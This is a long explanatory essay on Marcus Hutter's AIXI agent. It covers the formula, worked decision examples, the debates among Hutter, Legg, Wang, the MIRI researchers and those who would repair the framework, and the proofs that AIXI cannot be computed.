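# The Limits of AIXI as a Model of General Intelligence: Incomputability, No Place in the World, No Built-in Knowledge or Values

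## What AIXI is and how it chooses an action

AIXI is a mathematical definition of an agent that starts out knowing almost nothing, treats as possible every world that a computer program could simulate, and takes the action it expects to bring the most reward. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced it in 2000. No computer can run it, but researchers still discuss it as a model of general intelligence because it fully defines, in one line of mathematics, what an ideal learner would do with unlimited computing power.

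If computing power were unlimited, perfect chess would be trivial, since a machine could search every line of play. Driving a car would still be hard, as Hutter (2003) points out in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, because even stating the driver's problem exactly is a challenge. AIXI is a proposal for stating problems of that kind. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), placed AIXI at the far end of a continuum of machine intelligence, as the limit that real systems could approach but never reach.

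AIXI's critics and defenders repeatedly discuss the same few limits. AIXI is incomputable, and it is not part of the world it acts on. It begins with almost no knowledge of that world and has no values of its own, so it must learn from its inputs what brings reward.

### The cycle of actions and percepts

AIXI and its environment take turns. In each cycle, the agent sends out one action, such as a limb movement, and the environment returns one percept. A percept consists of an observation, such as a camera image, and a numerical reward. Nonzero rewards can be rare. A chess-playing agent might receive +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 after all other moves.

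The full sequence of actions and percepts so far is the history. An environment is a rule that gives the probability of each percept, given the history and the agent's latest action. The agent follows a policy, a rule that assigns an action to every history. Hutter models the agent and environment as machines that share a pair of tapes. In each cycle, the agent writes an action on one tape, the environment reads it and writes a percept on the other, and the agent reads that percept. Each machine also has a work tape that the other cannot read. The machines interact only through the shared tapes, and a percept can depend only on actions already taken.

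Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which programs learn from rewards. Its standard methods usually assume that the current state of the world contains everything the agent needs to know. AIXI does not assume this, and its "state" is the whole history, so by construction no state occurs twice. Hutter has in mind an agent for which one action and one percept together take about 65,000 bits, giving about 2<sup>65,536</sup> possible pairs, while the agent runs for perhaps 2<sup>32</sup> cycles, or around four billion. Such an agent cannot try everything or wait for a situation to repeat, so it has to generalise from what it has seen.

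### How far ahead the agent looks

The agent aims to maximise the sum of its rewards over a stretch of the future called its horizon, and someone has to decide how long that stretch is. One step is clearly too short, because a chess program that maximises only the reward of its next move has no reason to prepare a win twenty moves away. The simplest remedy is to give the agent a fixed lifetime of *m* cycles and count every reward up to cycle *m* equally.

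An infinite horizon avoids the need to choose an arbitrary number, but Hutter shows with a small example that it can make an agent postpone reward forever. In the example, any unbroken stretch of *s* days' work earns *s*² days of holiday, and only holidays carry reward. An agent with 110 days to live should work for 10 days and rest for the remaining 100. Working in shorter stretches earns less holiday, and alternating two days on with four days off would yield only 72 days of rest. An agent that lives forever can always do better by working a little longer before stopping, so it never stops and never receives any reward. Even an agent that knew the rules of the job perfectly would make this mistake, so the problem doesn't come from having to learn them.

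A discount avoids this by making later rewards count for less. If each cycle's reward counts for 99 per cent of the previous one's, the agent has an effective horizon of roughly a hundred cycles, so the designer has again picked a time scale. Hutter also considers a horizon that grows in proportion to the agent's age, and remarks that people rarely plan further ahead than about the number of years they have already lived. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) allows any discount whose weights add up to a finite total, provided a program can approximate those weights from below. A fixed lifetime is the special case with weight 1 up to cycle *m* and 0 afterwards.

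### Programs, complexity and Solomonoff's prediction method

If the agent knew its environment, it could work out the expected reward of each course of action and take the best one, as in ordinary decision theory. AIXI does not know its environment, so it needs a starting belief about what the environment might be. That belief comes from the theory of computation.

A Turing machine is a simple mathematical model of a computer: a device that reads and writes symbols on a tape according to a fixed list of rules. A universal Turing machine can imitate any other, given a suitable program, and a program is just a string of bits. Choose one universal machine and keep it fixed. This is the reference machine, and it makes it possible to say how complicated a thing is. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string *x*, written *K*(*x*), is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes the reference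 machine print *x*:

$$K(x) := \min_p \{\ell(p) : U(p) = x\}$$

Here $U$ is the reference machine and $\ell(p)$ is the length of program $p$. A string of a million ones has low complexity because a short program can print it. The sequence of results from a million coin flips almost certainly has a complexity of about a million bits, because no description is much shorter than the sequence itself. Changing the reference machine shifts these values by at most a constant. No program can compute $K$ exactly. One can only search for ever shorter programs, without knowing whether the latest one found is the shortest.

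The American researcher Ray Solomonoff turned program length into a method of prediction. Solomonoff (1964), in *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I*, gave each sequence of symbols a prior probability according to the lengths of the inputs that make a universal Turing machine produce it. A picture helps here. Feed the reference machine with fair coin flips in place of a program. The chance of hitting on one particular program of 10 bits is 1 in 1,024, and each extra bit halves it. The prior probability of a string *x* is the chance that the machine's output begins with *x*:

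$$M(x) := \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x*} 2^{-\ell(p)}$$

The sum includes every program whose output starts with *x*. To predict the next symbol, the method compares the total weight of the programs that continue with a 0 to that of the programs that continue with a 1. It keeps every explanation that fits the data, a principle that Hutter credits to Epicurus, and gives more weight to the simple ones, following Occam's razor.

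Solomonoff proved in 1978 that if some computable probability rule μ generates the data, his method's predictions converge to those of μ. For binary data, the expected squared errors, summed over an endless sequence, total at most about 0.35 × *K*(μ), plus a constant. For a source that takes 1,000 bits to describe, that limit is around 350. Given the binary digits of π, the method would eventually predict the next digit with near certainty. The theorem covers only pure prediction, where the predictor's output has no effect on what comes next. An agent whose actions change its world gets no such guarantee.

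Some programs halt or run forever without printing another symbol. Suppose that, of the programs consistent with the observations so far, those that print a 0 next carry 50 per cent of the weight, those that print a 1 carry 30 per cent, and the rest print nothing more. The probabilities of 0 and 1 then add up to 0.8. A probability assignment whose continuations may sum to less than one is called a semimeasure. Rescaling the probabilities would make them sum to one, but most definitions of AIXI omit this step.

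To get from prediction to action, Hutter let the programs read the agent's actions as input, so that each program becomes a candidate environment: give it the actions, and it prints percepts. The set of all environments to which an agent gives some probability is its hypothesis class. Leike and Hutter take the class to be every environment whose probabilities a program can approximate from below, and write AIXI's overall prediction as a weighted sum over it:

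$$\xi(e_{<t} \,\|\, a_{<t}) := \sum_{\nu \in \mathcal{M}} w_\nu \, \nu(e_{<t} \,\|\, a_{<t})$$

Each environment ν in the class $\mathcal{M}$ assigns a probability to the percepts $e$ so far, given the actions $a$. The universal mixture ξ is the sum of these probabilities, each weighted by $w_\nu$. The weights are the universal prior, which halves an environment's weight for each extra bit in its shortest program. Noisy environments need no special treatment, because a mixture of many deterministic programs can reproduce any noise that a program could describe.

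### The formula, read from the inside out

Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes the simplest version of AIXI, with a fixed lifetime of *m* cycles, in one line. In cycle *k* the agent takes the action

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{o_k r_k} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m r_m} [r_k + \cdots + r_m] \sum_{q\,:\,U(q,a_1..a_m)=o_1r_1..o_mr_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

where *a*, *o* and *r* stand for actions, observations and rewards, and *q* for a program.

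The sum on the far right measures how likely an imagined future is if the agent takes the actions in it. That future consists of actions and percepts for every cycle from *k* to *m*, attached to the real history so far. The reference machine runs every program with the past and imagined actions as input. The sum counts only the programs that print exactly the percepts in both the history and the imagined future, each with a weight of 2 to the minus its length. AIXI also learns through this sum, without a separate learning rule, because a program that gets any part of the real past wrong is permanently excluded.

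The next term, in square brackets, is the total reward in that imagined future. It excludes rewards already received, since no action can change them.

The alternating maxima and sums then turn these weighted totals into a decision, working backwards from the last cycle. For each action available in cycle *m*, AIXI adds up the weighted totals over all the percepts that could follow, and keeps the action with the largest sum. It uses these results to do the same for cycle *m* − 1, and so on back to the present, where the "arg max" at the front selects the action with the highest value. This procedure, known as expectimax, resembles a chess program's lookahead, but it averages over percepts where the chess program assumes the opponent's best reply.

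With two actions, two percepts and 20 cycles to go, the tree already has about a trillion branches, but it is finite. No computer can finish the innermost sum, because there are infinitely many programs and no general way to tell which of them will ever print the next percept.

Hutter gives a second form of the definition that some readers may find easier. In this form, AIXI considers every policy that agrees with its actions so far, runs each one against every program that fits the history, adds up the rewards with the same weights, and takes the next action of the policy with the highest total. He shows that the two forms always pick the same action. The weights need not add up to one in either form. Dividing by the total weight of the programs that fit the history would turn the values into proper expected rewards, but it wouldn't change the choice, because every action's value would be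 divided by the same number.

### A choice between two programs

As a simple example, suppose only two programs still fit the history, the agent can go left or right, and one cycle remains.

| | Length | Weight | Normalised weight | Reward for left | Reward for right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program A | 10 bits | 1/1,024 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Program B | 12 bits | 1/4,096 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.9 |

Program B is two bits longer, so it has a quarter of A's weight. Going left is worth 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24, and going right is worth 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18. AIXI goes left, even though the larger reward is on the right, because the world with that reward takes more bits to describe.

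Suppose the agent's first move was to the left, it received a reward of 0, and it now has another cycle. Under program A, the reward would have been 0.3, so this percept refutes A. A's weight falls to zero, and only program B remains. Moving left is now worth 0 and moving right is worth 0.9, so AIXI moves right.

The averages and the maxima have to alternate because AIXI can use each percept to choose its next action. With the same numbers, suppose AIXI knows from the start that it has two cycles. If it had to choose both actions in advance, its best plan would be to go left twice, worth 0.48. But the first percept will reveal which program is running, so AIXI can go left again if A is true, ending with 0.6, or switch to the right if B is true, ending with 0.9. Starting on the left is therefore worth 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.66. The formula includes this gain because the maximum over the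 second action comes after the sum over the first percept.

It also makes the agent explore when it expects the information to be useful enough. In a version of the example where left brings 0.3 under both programs, going left is safe but teaches the agent nothing, while going right brings 0.9 under B and 0 under A. With one cycle remaining, AIXI takes the safe 0.3. With three, going left throughout is worth 0.9, but trying right first and then choosing the better action based on the result is worth 1.02, so AIXI tries right first. Genewein and colleagues stress that AIXI needs no added bonus for novelty and stops experimenting once it expects further information to be of no use. It may still explore too little, because it judges the value of information by its own prior, and a prior that gives B too little weight would keep it going left forever.

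### What the designer supplies

The designer of an AIXI agent must choose three things: the reference machine, the sets of possible actions and percepts, and the horizon or discount. Hutter imagines, for example, a humanoid robot whose percepts would include camera images and microphone signals, and whose actions would drive motors and a loudspeaker. Leike and Hutter note that when two actions have exactly the same value, any rule for breaking the tie will do.

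The agent must learn everything else. AIXI's definition contains no physics, grammar or rules of chess, and no description of which events bring reward. The reward arrives as a number in the percept, and the agent has to infer from its history what produces that number.

Hutter called the theory "parameterless" in the abstract of *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000), which is a slight overstatement. Three years later he conceded that the model depends slightly on the choice of universal machine, and that the horizon is a significant arbitrary choice. He was not sure whether the choice of horizon hardly matters, so long as the horizon is large and simple to describe, or whether it would turn out to be a central problem for the theory. How much the choice of universal machine matters has since become one of the main disputes about AIXI.

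### Where the definition came from

AIXI combines sequential decision theory with Solomonoff's method of prediction. Sequential decision theory, which the mathematician Richard Bellman set out in the 1950s, describes how to act well over time in an environment whose probabilities are known. Solomonoff's method provides a way to predict when those probabilities are unknown. In 2000, Hutter replaced the true probabilities in decision theory with the universal mixture. He wrote the result AIξ, after the Greek letter xi that stands for the mixture, and "AIXI" spells the letter out.

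Hutter's book *Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2005) set out the theory in full mathematical detail. The standard introduction is now a 500-page textbook, *An Introduction to Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, Quarel and Catt, 2024), which explains the background more gradually and adds two decades of later results, including algorithms that approximate AIXI and that readers can program themselves. The textbook calls AIXI "the theoretical gold standard for intelligent behavior", a description that other researchers accept only in part.

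## Four views of what AIXI is good for

Nobody can run AIXI, but researchers have put it to three uses. Some treat it as a blueprint for engineers to approximate as closely as their computers allow. Others treat it as a bound, a level of performance that no agent can exceed. Researchers can also use it to reason about advanced agents, because they can prove things about an exactly defined agent, including what it would get wrong. An objection to one use often doesn't apply to the others. For instance, AIXI's incomputability makes it a poor blueprint, but it can still serve as a bound because a bound doesn't have to be reachable.

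Hutter and his closest collaborators regard AIXI mainly as an upper bound on intelligence. The computer scientist Pei Wang thinks it leaves out what makes a system intelligent. A group of AI safety researchers considers it the wrong foundation for an agent that is part of its world. Other researchers accept some of that criticism but want to repair the framework.

### AIXI as the upper limit of machine intelligence

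Shane Legg wrote his doctoral thesis under Hutter and later co-founded DeepMind. In *Machine Super Intelligence*, Legg (2008) described AIXI as a theoretical model of a superintelligent agent. The case for that description depends on three kinds of optimality.

Bayes-optimality is the simplest. Write $V_\nu^\pi$ for the total reward that a policy π can expect in environment ν. A policy is Bayes-optimal if no other policy has a higher average over all the environments that the agent considers possible, with the agent's own prior supplying the weights:

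$$V_\xi^\pi = \sum_{\nu \in \mathcal{M}} w_\nu \, V_\nu^\pi$$

AIXI maximises this average by definition. Genewein and colleagues call this the precise sense in which AIXI is optimal. Other agents may beat it in particular environments, but none has a higher expected reward under the universal prior.

Suppose there are two possible environments. A specialist policy earns 0.9 in the first and 0.1 in the second, a generalist earns 0.5 in both, and a third policy earns 0.4 in the first and 0.5 in the second. If the prior gives the first environment a weight of 0.8, the specialist is Bayes-optimal, with an average of 0.74 against 0.5 for the generalist. If the weights are reversed, the specialist's average drops to 0.26 and the generalist is Bayes-optimal.

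Pareto optimality does not depend on weights. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and strictly better in at least one. The third policy fails because the generalist beats it in the first environment and equals it in the second. The specialist and the generalist both pass. Hutter proved that AIXI passes too. This seemed to show that no agent could do better than AIXI in one environment without doing worse in another, but later theorems showed that the guarantee is much weaker than it sounds.

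The remaining claim is about performance after long experience. In some classes of environment, a single policy can eventually do as well as an agent that knew the true environment from the start. Hutter proved that for any such class, an agent that mixes the environments in AIXI's way will also eventually do as well. The restriction to such classes matters because, if one wrong move at the start can shut an agent out of all later reward, no agent that begins in ignorance can be sure of avoiding it. Legg worked out which well-known classes meet the condition. They include certain environments in which the agent can always get from any state to any other, so no mistake is permanent. He took the variety of these classes as further support for calling AIXI superintelligent, though he acknowledged that AIXI, unlike Solomonoff's predictor, has no general guarantee of learning quickly.

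### A scale with AIXI at the top

If AIXI is the most intelligent agent possible, its theory should also provide a way to measure intelligence. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) wanted a scale that could include people, dogs, flies, robots and chatbots. IQ would not work because it ranks a person against a population. A population of machines would change with every advance in technology, and some machines might outperform others by many orders of magnitude.

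Legg and Hutter collected definitions of intelligence from psychologists and AI researchers and condensed them into one: an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". The goals take the form of rewards, for the same reason that experimenters reward animals with food: nobody can explain the task to a rat. The drawback is that a low score may only mean that the agent never worked out what the task was. As a formula, the measure is

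$$\Upsilon(\pi) := \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} \, V_\mu^\pi$$

Here $E$ is the set of computable environments whose total reward never exceeds 1, $K(\mu)$ is the complexity of environment $\mu$ in bits, and $V_\mu^\pi$ is agent $\pi$'s expected total reward in $\mu$. Simple environments dominate the sum. Adding half a point of expected reward in one environment with a complexity of 10 bits raises the score as much as adding half a point in each of 1,024 environments with a complexity of 20 bits.

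This is essentially the same average that defines Bayes-optimality, with the universal prior as the weights. AIXI therefore ranks highest as long as the measure and the agent use the same reference machine, but this ranking only restates its Bayes-optimality and adds no evidence for it. Legg and Hutter believed that the equation captures machine intelligence in the broadest reasonable sense. Anyone who agrees has to accept AIXI as the upper limit, but a critic who doubts that AIXI is the ideal can reject the measure for the same reasons.

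*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses the emphasis on performance across many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor used to justify giving simple environments more weight. Legg and Veness (2011) noted in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that a program can compute the measure only in the limit, so it cannot be used directly as a test.

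### The DeepMind report's assessment

The 2026 Google DeepMind report by Genewein and colleagues, who include Hutter and Legg, makes the most recent case for AIXI as a bound. It describes two ways to reduce uncertainty about superintelligence. Forecasters can extrapolate from today's systems, at the risk that superintelligence will be very different, or they can reason down from the theoretical limit. The report uses the Legg–Hutter scale informally and marks three points on it. Human-level AI roughly matches the median person on most cognitive tasks. A superintelligence would reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who worked on a single problem for ten years, and AIXI is the upper end of the scale.

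The bound applies to learning methods, so a fair comparison is between AIXI and the procedure that trains a language model. To compare AIXI fairly with the trained model, one would first have to give it the same training data. Even then, a specialised method might beat AIXI on a fixed set of benchmarks. Genewein and colleagues claim only that AIXI eventually wins as the set of tasks grows broader. Their claim also assumes that a Turing machine can simulate every physical process, which most scientists accept but the physicist Roger Penrose disputes.

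They rate AIXI much lower as a blueprint. They compare it to thermodynamics, which does not immediately tell anyone how to build a modern combustion engine. The comparison is apt because thermodynamics also limits the efficiency of engines that nobody has designed yet. Algorithms that approximate AIXI from below exist and improve with more computing power, but the brute-force versions need very rapidly growing resources for steady gains. The report argues that large-scale pretraining may approximate AIXI in another way, but it grants that AIXI's theory has not been the main driver of modern AI. Legg similarly wrote in 2008 that the theory's main use so far was as a tool for studying superintelligence mathematically.

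Genewein and colleagues also concede that AIXI cannot represent itself, or another AIXI, as part of the world, because it considers only computable environments and is itself incomputable. They add that an average over all computable worlds may be the wrong standard for systems that have to be useful in this one. Restricting the set of worlds would require strong assumptions about which ones matter. The choice of reference machine, which theorists often treat as irrelevant in the limit, may matter in practice. As a remedy, Genewein and colleagues suggest training on as much data as possible from the sources people care about.

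### Intelligence as coping with too little

Pei Wang has argued since the 1990s that a theory that gives an agent unlimited resources is no longer about intelligence. In *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* (2019), he defined intelligence as adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources.

"Insufficient" is a stronger condition than "limited". A pocket calculator has limited resources, but they are sufficient for every sum it accepts. An intelligent system, in Wang's sense, has finite speed and memory, yet it must be open to tasks beyond its present skills and to evidence that contradicts its beliefs. It also works in real time, so new tasks can arrive at any moment, and a correct answer that comes too late may be worthless.

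Such a system can never be sure it has found the best solution, because it must always leave some possibilities unexamined. It can only do as well as its experience and the available time allow, which is what Wang means by intelligence. Every intelligence test he knows of has a time limit, whether stated or implied. AIXI basically solves a problem by checking every possibility and picking the best, which people do not usually call intelligent.

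Legg and Hutter had rejected this view in 2007, and Wang's online book *A General Theory of Intelligence* quotes their argument. They wrote that if someone discovered a vastly more powerful kind of computer, it would be odd to deny that the machines built with it were intelligent. And if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, nobody would call the rat more intelligent because it did so with a smaller brain.

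Wang replies that every theory idealises, but a theory that removes a defining feature of its subject is no longer relevant to it. He adds that a system with limited resources does not necessarily converge to an unlimited one as its resources grow. If he is right, AIXI may not be the limit that real systems approach, and their distance from it would reveal little about how intelligent they are. Adding a time limit to AIXI afterwards would not help either. In *The assumptions on knowledge and resources in models of rationality* (2011), Wang argued that minor revisions of the traditional models cannot produce the theory he wants, which has to start from the shortage of knowledge and resources.

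He also thinks most tests measure the wrong quantity. In *The Comparison and Measurement of Artificial Intelligence*, Wang (2022) proposed that if *S*(*t*) is a system's problem-solving score at time *t*, intelligence is closer to *S*′(*t*), the rate at which the score rises with experience. An ordinary program may have a high score and a rate of zero. A typical machine-learning system improves during training, and then its rate falls towards zero. Wang's own design, the Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System (NARS), should keep improving at a roughly constant rate. The original IQ was a rate of this kind, since it divided a child's mental age by the child's actual age. A high score is decent evidence of fast learning in people, who start life with similar abilities, but not in machines, because a designer can build the skill in.

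Wang groups the Legg–Hutter measure with measures of performance on all tasks. Quick learners do score higher on it, because slow learners miss early rewards, but an agent's score does not depend on how much computing time and memory it uses to learn.

Wang judges AIXI less harshly than these arguments might suggest. He assesses definitions by four criteria from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap: similarity to ordinary usage, exactness, fruitfulness and simplicity. He admires the exactness and simplicity of Legg and Hutter's definition but faults it on similarity to ordinary usage and fruitfulness. He concludes that NARS and AIXI address fundamentally different problems. Crosby and Shevlin (2020) also prefer Wang's definition to AIXI, which they consider an extreme case of building a theory almost entirely around solving tasks. But they want a definition of intelligence to give capabilities some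 role, which would bring it closer to how people use the word for animals and human experts.

### The wrong foundation for an agent inside the world

Rob Bensinger, Nate Soares, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an organisation in Berkeley, California, known for its theoretical work on the safety of advanced AI. Their objection would apply even if computing power were unlimited.

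AIXI is a dualist agent, defined as separate from its environment and connected to it only through actions and percepts. A real AI would be an embedded agent, a program running on hardware that obeys the same physics as everything else it reasons about. None of the programs that AIXI considers as possible worlds contains the computation that chooses AIXI's actions. Critics usually illustrate this with an AIXI that sees no danger in dropping an anvil on its own computer.

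They see the anvil as a symptom of a deeper problem. A physical theory describes particles and fields, not experiences. To test such a theory against what it observes, an embedded agent needs a rule for which physical events count as its own observations, which they call a bridge hypothesis. AIXI never needs one, because its definition supplies the percepts. Suppose engineers attach a new camera. AIXI's designer chose the set of possible percepts in advance, and the theory has no step for extending it. An agent that understood itself as a machine could treat the camera as one more change in the physical world and work out what it meant for its observations.

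An embedded agent is also smaller than the world it has to model, so it cannot simulate that world atom by atom. It is made of parts that it may be able to alter, so it would need some way to judge whether the altered version would still pursue the same goals. These questions do not arise in AIXI's framework, so the critics doubt that a better approximation of AIXI would answer them.

The critics want a theory that people could use to build an agent with reliable goals. They think a sufficiently capable machine might well work out its own place in the world, but not necessarily in a way its designers could understand or check. They still find AIXI useful as a worked example of failure, because its definition is so exact that they can trace its mistakes to particular assumptions.

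### A sound framework in need of repair

Other researchers accept that AIXI has these gaps and conclude that someone should fill them. They include Laurent Orseau and Cole Wyeth, who both co-wrote the DeepMind report, and Alexander Meulemans and his colleagues. Orseau has designed variants of AIXI with different goals, including one that seeks knowledge instead of reward. Meulemans and his colleagues changed what AIXI can believe about itself. Their 2025 theory, according to Genewein and colleagues, lets an agent reason about environments that contain it and other universal agents.

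Those who want to repair AIXI argue that critics have stated most of their objections informally, so it is often unclear how far each one applies. No program computes AIXI, for example, so it has no source code. The argument that it would do badly against an opponent who could read its source code can therefore apply only to a particular approximation, whose details may change the result. Situations in which others can read an agent's inner workings are also rare. A patient would be just as helpless if a doctor offered treatment only when a brain scan showed a certain pattern, but few people would take that as proof that humans lack general intelligence.

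AIXI's dualism may also be less of a handicap than it looks. People lived for thousands of years believing that their minds were separate from their bodies, yet they survived and eventually discovered neuroscience. Pain presumably helped by teaching them to protect bodies they did not understand. The usual methods of training language models do not specifically address embeddedness either, though many researchers expect those methods to produce very capable agents. If engineers can work around the problem for language models, a small change to AIXI might also be enough.

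Defenders of the framework answer objections like Wang's by treating AIXI as the limit that real systems approach. Real systems must work with limited resources, but nobody can yet say how future systems will do so, and a theory that depends on one method could date quickly. On goals, they argue that the reward signal reflects the period when Hutter devised AIXI and is not essential to the theory. A designer could replace it with a utility function, a rule within the agent's definition that assigns a value to each outcome, provided the function meets some mild mathematical conditions. Choosing a function that reflects human values would remain about as hard as the whole problem of making AI safe, but it would become a separate task from describing how a capable agent learns and plans.

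The same defenders admit that AIXI does not cover machines that rewrite their own code, and that many of the criticisms are roughly right. They complain that too few critics have tried to turn an objection into a theorem. Researchers in computational complexity often get useful results from the obstacles they run into. An exact account of where AIXI fails might likewise show what else an agent needs before it can understand or improve itself, and it would be valuable even to someone who hoped never to build such an agent.

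### Where the views part

The disagreements concern four properties of AIXI.

- Computability: Hutter and Legg expect increasingly powerful systems to approach AIXI. Wang denies that systems with limited resources must converge to it.
- Prior knowledge: the dispute is over whether experience can correct a bad choice of reference machine when the agent's own actions decide what it gets to experience.
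- Place in the world: the MIRI researchers want a new theory that treats the agent as a physical thing from the outset. Wyeth, Orseau and Meulemans look for changes that would leave most of Hutter's mathematics intact.
- Values: those who would replace the reward signal with a utility function still have to say where the function comes from, and whether the agent would pursue what its designers meant by it.

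## Why AIXI cannot be computed

AIXI's choices depend on what every program will print, and no general method can find that out. Everyone in the debate accepts this, but they disagree about whether it is a technicality or a reason to stop treating AIXI as a guide to building real agents.

Genewein and colleagues call incomputability the theory's "big crux", but they think that with the right algorithms, more computing power and data should keep raising an agent's score on the Legg–Hutter measure. Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter argue that an ideal agent can be incomputable as long as an ordinary computer can approach it. They then work out which versions of AIXI meet that condition.

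### Telling a slow program from a silent one

Suppose a program has run for a billion steps without printing anything. It may still be doing a long calculation, or it may be stuck in an endless loop. An expert can recognise some endless loops, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no single procedure can recognise them all. If a checker could correctly report whether any given program will ever print a symbol, someone could write a program that runs the checker on its own code, prints a symbol if the checker reports that it never will, and prints nothing otherwise. The checker would be wrong about that program, so no such checker can exist. This is a version of the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a program will ever stop.

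The earlier example with two programs shows how this affects AIXI. The 10-bit program A gave a reward of 0.3 for going left, the 12-bit program B gave 0.9 for going right, and AIXI went left. We can add an 11-bit program, C, that is still running. If C ever produces output that fits the history, it will give a reward of 0.9 for going right and 0 for going left. A fourth program, D, has 9 bits and is even slower. If it ever produces output, it will give the same rewards as A.

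| Programs that have printed so far | Relative weights | Value of left | Value of right | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 4 : 1 | 0.24 | 0.18 | left |
| A, B and C | 4 : 1 : 2 | 0.17 | 0.39 | right |
| A, B, C and D | 4 : 1 : 2 : 8 | 0.24 | 0.18 | left |

Nobody can predict when either switch will happen, or whether it will. If C and D never produce any output, left was the correct choice from the start, but nobody could confirm this by waiting.

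A single program of 14 bits or more could not have changed the first choice, because its weight would have been too small. An agent could therefore ignore very long programs at little risk, but not slow ones, because a short program with a large weight may run for an extremely long time before it prints anything.

Leike and Hutter proved that AIXI's choices are incomputable, whichever reference machine the designer picks. The incomputable sum in AIXI's formula does not by itself prove this, because a program might find the right action without computing the sum. If a program could compute AIXI's choices, someone could build an environment that runs this program and gives a reward of 0 for as long as the agent does what the program predicts. Once the agent does anything else, the environment gives a reward of 1 in every cycle from then on.

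This environment is computable, so AIXI gives it some weight, say one in a million. AIXI learns to predict the rewards of its own course of action, so as it keeps receiving zeros, the average reward it expects approaches zero and eventually falls below one in a million. But the expected average reward from deviating would be at least one in a million, because deviating gives a reward of 1 forever in an environment with at least that much weight. AIXI always takes the action with the highest expected reward, so it would have to deviate from its own choices, which is a contradiction.

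If an agent's lifetime is fixed at *m* cycles, its best policy is technically computable. Only finitely many policies differ from each other within *m* cycles, so some program contains the best one as a lookup table, but nobody can work out which table that is. Leike and Hutter therefore ask for a single program that works for every lifetime.

### The price of learning every computable pattern

In 1963, the philosopher Hilary Putnam published an argument which shows that a cleverer definition of Solomonoff's prior could not remove its incomputability. Putnam's target was Rudolf Carnap's inductive logic. According to *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine* (Sterkenburg, 2018), Putnam took Carnap to be aiming at a universal learning machine and offered a proof that no such machine can exist.

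Putnam required a prediction machine to be computable and, whenever the data follow a computable pattern, to eventually give the correct next symbol a probability above one half at every step. No machine can meet both requirements, because any computable candidate fails on a sequence built from its own predictions. Each symbol in this sequence is 0 if the candidate, given the earlier symbols, assigns 1 a probability above one half, and 1 otherwise. The sequence is computable because the candidate is, but the candidate never gives the correct next symbol a probability above one half.

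For example, Putnam's recipe defeats Laplace's rule of succession, a simple predictor that sets the chance of a 1 at (ones so far + 1) / (symbols so far + 2). Before any data, the rule gives 1/2, so the recipe writes a 1. The rule then gives 2/3, so the recipe writes a 0. The next two probabilities are 1/2 and 3/5, and the sequence continues 1, 0, 1, 0 forever. Laplace's rule never learns this simple pattern. A better predictor would learn to expect the alternation, but the recipe would then produce a different sequence that defeats that predictor too.

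Putnam thought that working scientists escape this problem. They keep a list of the hypotheses that people have proposed, and rely on the earliest one that still fits the data. If anyone proposes the true hypothesis, this method will eventually settle on it. Sterkenburg, building on earlier work by Kevin Kelly and colleagues, replies that the method depends on an outside supply of hypotheses, and that Carnap's machine would do just as well with the same supply. No program can list all the computable hypotheses and nothing else, so a supply that includes them all is incomputable.

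Solomonoff's method learns every computable sequence, so Putnam's argument implies that neither it nor any equally general rival can be computable. It is reasonable to criticize AIXI for being incomputable, but not to also ask for a computable agent that learns everything AIXI's predictor can.

A computable predictor can learn every sequence up to a given complexity only if its own complexity is at least roughly as high. Shane Legg's *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006) shows that for every computable predictor there is a sequence it gets wrong at every step. The program for this sequence needs to be only slightly longer than the predictor, since it runs the predictor and reverses each answer. A predictor much simpler than 1,000 bits therefore cannot learn every sequence with a complexity of up to 1,000 bits, because the sequence that defeats it is one of them.

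Predictors this powerful do exist. One example stores the number of programs of up to 1,000 bits that keep printing forever. At each step, it runs all programs of up to 1,000 bits in parallel until that many have printed enough symbols, then copies its prediction from one of those that fits the data. Eventually only the programs that print forever are left, so the predictor stops making mistakes. It takes about 1,020 bits plus a constant, which is tiny compared with ordinary software. However, no program can compute the number to store, because that would require solving the halting problem.

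Legg also found that every consistent formal system has a complexity limit. For any level of complexity above that limit, nobody can use the system to prove that a particular predictor learns every sequence up to that level. If such a proof existed, a short program could find it by searching through all proofs, then print the predictor. That program would be a short description of the predictor, which is impossible because a predictor that powerful has no short description. Legg estimated that the limit is around 1,000 bits for reasonable choices of formal system and reference machine. He drew the same conclusions for reinforcement learners, because an agent has to predict which actions will bring reward. He thought that developing very general learning algorithms must at some point become mainly experimental.

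Legg proved that one fixed, simple predictor can learn any sequence whose *n*th symbol some program can produce in fewer than 2<sup>*n*</sup> steps. That allows about 10<sup>30</sup> steps for the hundredth symbol, so the sequences that require a complex predictor are ones that nobody could generate in practice. If no natural process generates them either, an engineer loses little by being unable to predict them. But the simple predictor is also impractical, because by the hundredth symbol it has to run every program of up to 100 bits. Legg's theorems do rule out a short, computable formula with the full generality of Solomonoff's.

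### Degrees of incomputability

Some incomputable problems are harder than others, and logicians rank problems in the arithmetical hierarchy. At the bottom are questions that a program can always settle, such as whether a given number is prime. One step up are questions like "Will this program ever print a symbol?". If the answer is yes, running the program will eventually show it, but if the answer is no, running it never will. A harder question is "Will this program go on printing symbols forever?", which amounts to infinitely many questions of the easier kind, one for each symbol.

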